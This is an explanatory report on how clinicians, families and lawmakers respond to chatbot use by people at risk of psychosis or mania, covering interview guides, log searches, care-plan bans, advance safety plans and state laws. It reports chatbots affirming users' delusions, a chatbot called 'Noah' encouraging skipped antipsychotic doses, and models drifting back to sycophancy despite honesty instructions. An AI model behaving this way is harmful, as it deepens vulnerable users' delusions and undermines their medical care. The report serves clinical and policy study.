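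In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous describes sending more than 100 clinicians an invented case about a man with OCD who has stopped going to a helpful support group and spends several hours a night with a chatbot that understands him "better than anyone". Most responded with curiosity, but many did not explore how much he used the chatbot and in what pattern. Torous would ask about both, as well as what the man talks about, how he feels afterwards, what the chatbot has replaced and whether he would share a transcript.

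Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, offer a fuller interview guide. The questions below are shortened, and the last column gives examples of what each might uncover:

| Area | Question | What the answer might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Which tools do you use, and how often? | Long sessions every night |
| Why | What does AI give you that nothing else does? | A four-month wait for a therapist |
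| Attachment | What is it like when you can't use it? | Grief, or only inconvenience |
| Reality and risk | Has it responded to your beliefs differently from other people? | A suspicion that only the chatbot shares |
| Reality and risk | Has it played a part in decisions about medication? | Skipped doses, as with the 19-year-old and "Noah" |
| Effect on functioning | Has it changed your sleep? | A possible early sign of mania |

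Hudon and colleagues don't think every patient needs all the questions. They based the guide on published research and their own judgement, and nobody has yet validated it. None of the questions is directly about integration. A clinician could add, "What has the chatbot told you about your life that you haven't checked with anyone?"

### Reading the conversations together

Patients may admit to using a chatbot but leave out what it told them, so Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that clinicians go through excerpts of the chats with them. Reading all of the chats is rarely practical. Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT was more than a million words long, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

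Searching a patient's conversations is quicker than reading them in full. If the 19-year-old had let his doctors search his for the name of his antipsychotic, they might have found Noah's advice in minutes. A patient could agree to such a search without letting anyone read the rest, which may include confessions and other people's secrets. Someone who already feels watched may still see the request as surveillance, so the patient should be able to refuse without losing any care.

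### Limits during an episode, and the family's part

Shah and Morrin explain how the hospital justified writing "no ChatGPT" into a manic patient's care plan. The ban restricted his right under the European Convention on Human Rights to receive information. The team considered this proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use, the chatbot had contradicted medical advice, and the ban was temporary and regularly reviewed. By the time he went home, he had recovered some insight, and the restriction continued with his consent.

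Clinicians differ over how quickly patients should reduce their chatbot use. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* advises pausing harmful AI exposure as part of a first response. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* suggests that clinicians consider a gradual reduction, as with other behavioural addictions. A pause may suit a manic man who is typing all night and needs to sleep now. Gradual reduction may be better for a lonely woman who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year, since she may need time to find other company.

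In *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026), Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues recommend cutting overnight and intensive use, choosing settings that make the chatbot challenge the user more, and checking new beliefs with an outside source. They describe this advice as pragmatic because there is so little data. They also want clinicians to record what happens when a patient stops using the chatbot for a while. If the patient becomes less certain of a delusion, the chatbot may have been sustaining it, but the patient will often be sleeping more too, which could also explain the change.

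Relatives are often the first to notice a change. The manic patient's partner and a friend brought him to the emergency department, and his family restricted his access to his laptop. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose teaching families to watch for withdrawal and changes in mood. An expert quoted by TIME adds spending excessive time with any AI system and becoming increasingly obsessed with fringe ideologies. Taking away a laptop can make a frightened person more suspicious, so it is better to agree on limits before anyone is ill.

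### An advance plan for relapse

In *Delusions by design*, Morrin and colleagues propose that patients and clinicians write a digital safety plan together while the patient is well. According to *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025), the patient lists themes from earlier delusions and describes the first signs of relapse. The plan gives the chatbot "permission" to "gently intervene" if the pattern returns. The patient can also write an anchoring message to their future self, for the chatbot to show when they may be losing touch with reality.

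A plan for someone like Ms. A might work as follows. She and her psychiatrist go back over her first episode and write down the theme, a hidden digital version of her brother, and the warning signs, which are lost sleep and a feeling that messages are meant for her. She saves these as standing instructions, which the software adds to every conversation. The instructions tell the chatbot to stop discussing the theme if it appears with a warning sign, ask when she last slept and show her message:

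"You have believed this before, after nights without sleep, and it felt just as true. Call your sister before you write anything else."

The plan has an advantage over a standard crisis banner because it can respond to a belief that is harmless for most people but dangerous for her. She may also trust her own words more than a company's. But like the advance directives that Pendse and colleagues propose, the plan depends on the chatbot finding out about lost sleep and on the patient not switching to another app. It could also fail in other ways:

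- **Recognition:** the chatbot could mistake ordinary grief for relapse, or miss the delusion if she describes it in new words.
- **Persistence:** in Luthra's experiment, models told to be honest went back to affirming delusions within a few turns. A saved instruction could lose its influence in the same way.
- **Control:** she can delete the instructions. Before her first admission she told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy", so the same feature can also feed a delusion.
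- **Trust:** *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes that the AI itself often becomes the object of the delusion. During her second episode, Ms. A believed ChatGPT was "phishing" her, so she might have taken a message in her own words as part of the trick.

Developers could address some of these problems by keeping the plan outside the conversation. A separate program could check each message against it and display the anchoring text unchanged. The patient could also choose a delay of several days before any deletion took effect. But the company would then hold a detailed psychiatric history, and the patient would need to know who could see it.

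The plan also conflicts with advice from the American Psychological Association, which wants developers to limit chatbots' memory so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. It also tells users to be extremely cautious about sharing sensitive information. An advance plan requires the chatbot to remember some of a patient's most sensitive information. Storing only the plan, and no other personal details, would be a reasonable compromise.

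Morrin and colleagues say in an earlier version of the paper that patients and clinicians must help design these tools and that researchers must urgently test them. Studies of crisis plans without a chatbot have had mixed results. In a trial of 160 people that Claire Henderson and colleagues published in 2004, 13% of those who wrote a joint crisis plan with their clinicians later received compulsory treatment, compared with 27% of those who did not. A trial of 569 people published in 2013 found almost no difference. A paper plan may therefore help some patients, and a new trial should test whether putting it into a chatbot adds anything.

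### No use or safer use?

Østergaard warns people prone to mental illness to be very cautious with chatbots, according to Aarhus University. He also thinks chatbots should go through rigorous clinical trials before anyone uses them as therapy, according to Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania*. Morrin and colleagues don't recommend avoiding AI altogether, because they expect it to become part of everyday life. They suggest that a predictable, friendly chatbot could distract someone with schizophrenia from threatening voices. They haven't tested this, and the chatbot could make things worse if it later joined in a delusion.

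The psychiatrist Thomas Insel calls talking to a chatbot about one's mental health "the opposite of therapy", because therapy is meant to challenge people (Aspen Public Radio, 2026). But he also told Michigan Public that a patient could use a chatbot to decide what to bring to a session.

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey in which 54% of psychologists were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about certain patients using them. Of those whose patients had ongoing conversations with a chatbot, 68% said patients felt supported or validated, 36% saw some dependency developing and 15% saw distorted thinking or delusions developing. These are percentages of psychologists, so the 15% is not the rate of delusions among patients. Only 1,242 of the more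 than 22,000 people invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

In its guide for the public, the APA accepts some forms of reflection with chatbots, such as organising thoughts and preparing for appointments, according to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*. The APA also tells people to check health information with a practitioner, ask the chatbot to challenge their thinking and keep its use from interfering with sleep or social life.

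Protecting sleep is the best supported of these suggestions for anyone at risk of mania. Asking the chatbot to challenge one's thinking is less certain to help, especially if it gives a ruminating person more explanations to dwell on.

Much of the disagreement goes away if advice depends on the patient's current state. Hamilton Morrin helped write both the proposal for safer use and the case report in which a ward banned ChatGPT. During acute psychosis or mania, the patient loses little from a short ban, which removes one possible source of false reassurance. A permanent ban for everyone with a diagnosis would be harder to justify, because it could take away something useful and lead patients to hide their use. But no trial has compared abstinence with safer use, either during an acute episode or outside one.

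### Planned research

Østergaard has proposed three kinds of study. Clinicians would first publish case reports with patients' consent, and a few have now appeared. Researchers would also interview people who became delusional while using a chatbot. The most ambitious studies would be experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity as they talk to a chatbot. These could test a chatbot's effects on people, though probably not its effects on the patients at greatest risk.

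The University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. According to López González, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma wants to distinguish three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of illness, just as taking many showers is a sign that one of his patients is becoming manic. It may bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make an illness start sooner or become more severe.

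The records could show whether long conversations began before or after the first symptoms, but the last two possibilities will be hard to tell apart. Sarma also hopes to find markers of an approaching crisis that companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. Screening the general public for such markers would raise the same problem of false alarms as OpenAI's weekly estimates.

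### General chatbots and medical-device law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do. A company that says its chatbot treats depression has to meet the rules for devices, but the maker of a general assistant usually doesn't, even if millions of people talk to it about their depression.

The American Psychological Association notes that wellness apps can also avoid regulation as devices if they make no medical claims. It wants lawmakers to close this gap, possibly through a new system shared between agencies, and to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It also calls on developers to submit models intended for wellness or mental health support to independent audits before release. Those audits would not cover a general chatbot whose maker doesn't intend it for support.

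Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that companies have a duty to test a model for psychological risks before release, then monitor it and report harm for as long as the product is in use, much as drug companies report side effects. This would suit chatbots better than a one-time approval, because a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### State laws

American states have acted faster than the federal government. The main laws that bear on this kind of use are:

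| Law | What it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | Therapy offered to the public, and licensed therapists' use of AI | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. AI may help with administration but may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself |
| New York, November 2025 | AI designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship | The operator must have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Users must be reminded at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person |
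| California, January 2026 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | The operator must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for crisis referral. Known minors must get a reminder to take a break every three hours |

California's definition looks broad enough to include a general-purpose chatbot with memory, though companies could dispute this. New York's definition depends more on what the designer intended.

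Both companion laws focus on suicide and on users mistaking a chatbot for a person. Neither specifically requires a company to detect mania or to stop its chatbot from endorsing a delusion. A manic adult in New York who started typing at 11 p.m. might get reminders at 2 and 5 a.m. that the chatbot isn't human. Ms. A already knew how language models work, so being told that ChatGPT wasn't human would have given her little new information.

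In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and territories wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against the harm caused by "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter created no new legal duties, but attorneys general can use existing consumer-protection laws. Florida and eight other states have since sued OpenAI.

### The objection to banning AI therapy

Pirate Wires (2025) calls the Illinois ban counterproductive. It argues that a general chatbot used without guidance is far more likely than one built for therapy to affirm whatever a person says, yet the ban affects both. The law's wording makes the problem worse because it applies to services offered as therapy. A company that advertises an AI therapist has to leave the market or change its claims, but people in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about their marriages.

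The objection is strong if purpose-built chatbots are safer. Trained staff monitored Therabot, which had evidence from a trial, and a ban could keep such a product from people with no therapist. But some chatbots sold for therapy did worse than general models in a 2025 test by Jared Moore and colleagues, so the label "therapy" doesn't guarantee safety. A law could instead require evidence and supervision from anyone offering AI therapy, and set minimum standards for how general chatbots respond to people in crisis.

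### Have any of these measures been evaluated?

No published study has shown that asking about chatbot use, reading logs, setting limits or writing an advance plan prevents relapse. Olisaeloka and colleagues say that prevention strategies still need testing. Asking about chatbot use takes little time and is unlikely to do much harm, so clinicians can reasonably start before there is evidence that it works. Advance plans and long-term bans are riskier and need trials before clinicians adopt them.

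The laws haven't been shown to reduce harm either. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made, but a rise could mean better detection, more false alarms or more people in distress. Comparing states will also be difficult if companies make the same changes everywhere.

The Illinois ban would be easier to study. Researchers could ask people there and in neighbouring states whether they had lost access to a therapy chatbot and, if so, whether they found a therapist, turned to ChatGPT or went without help.
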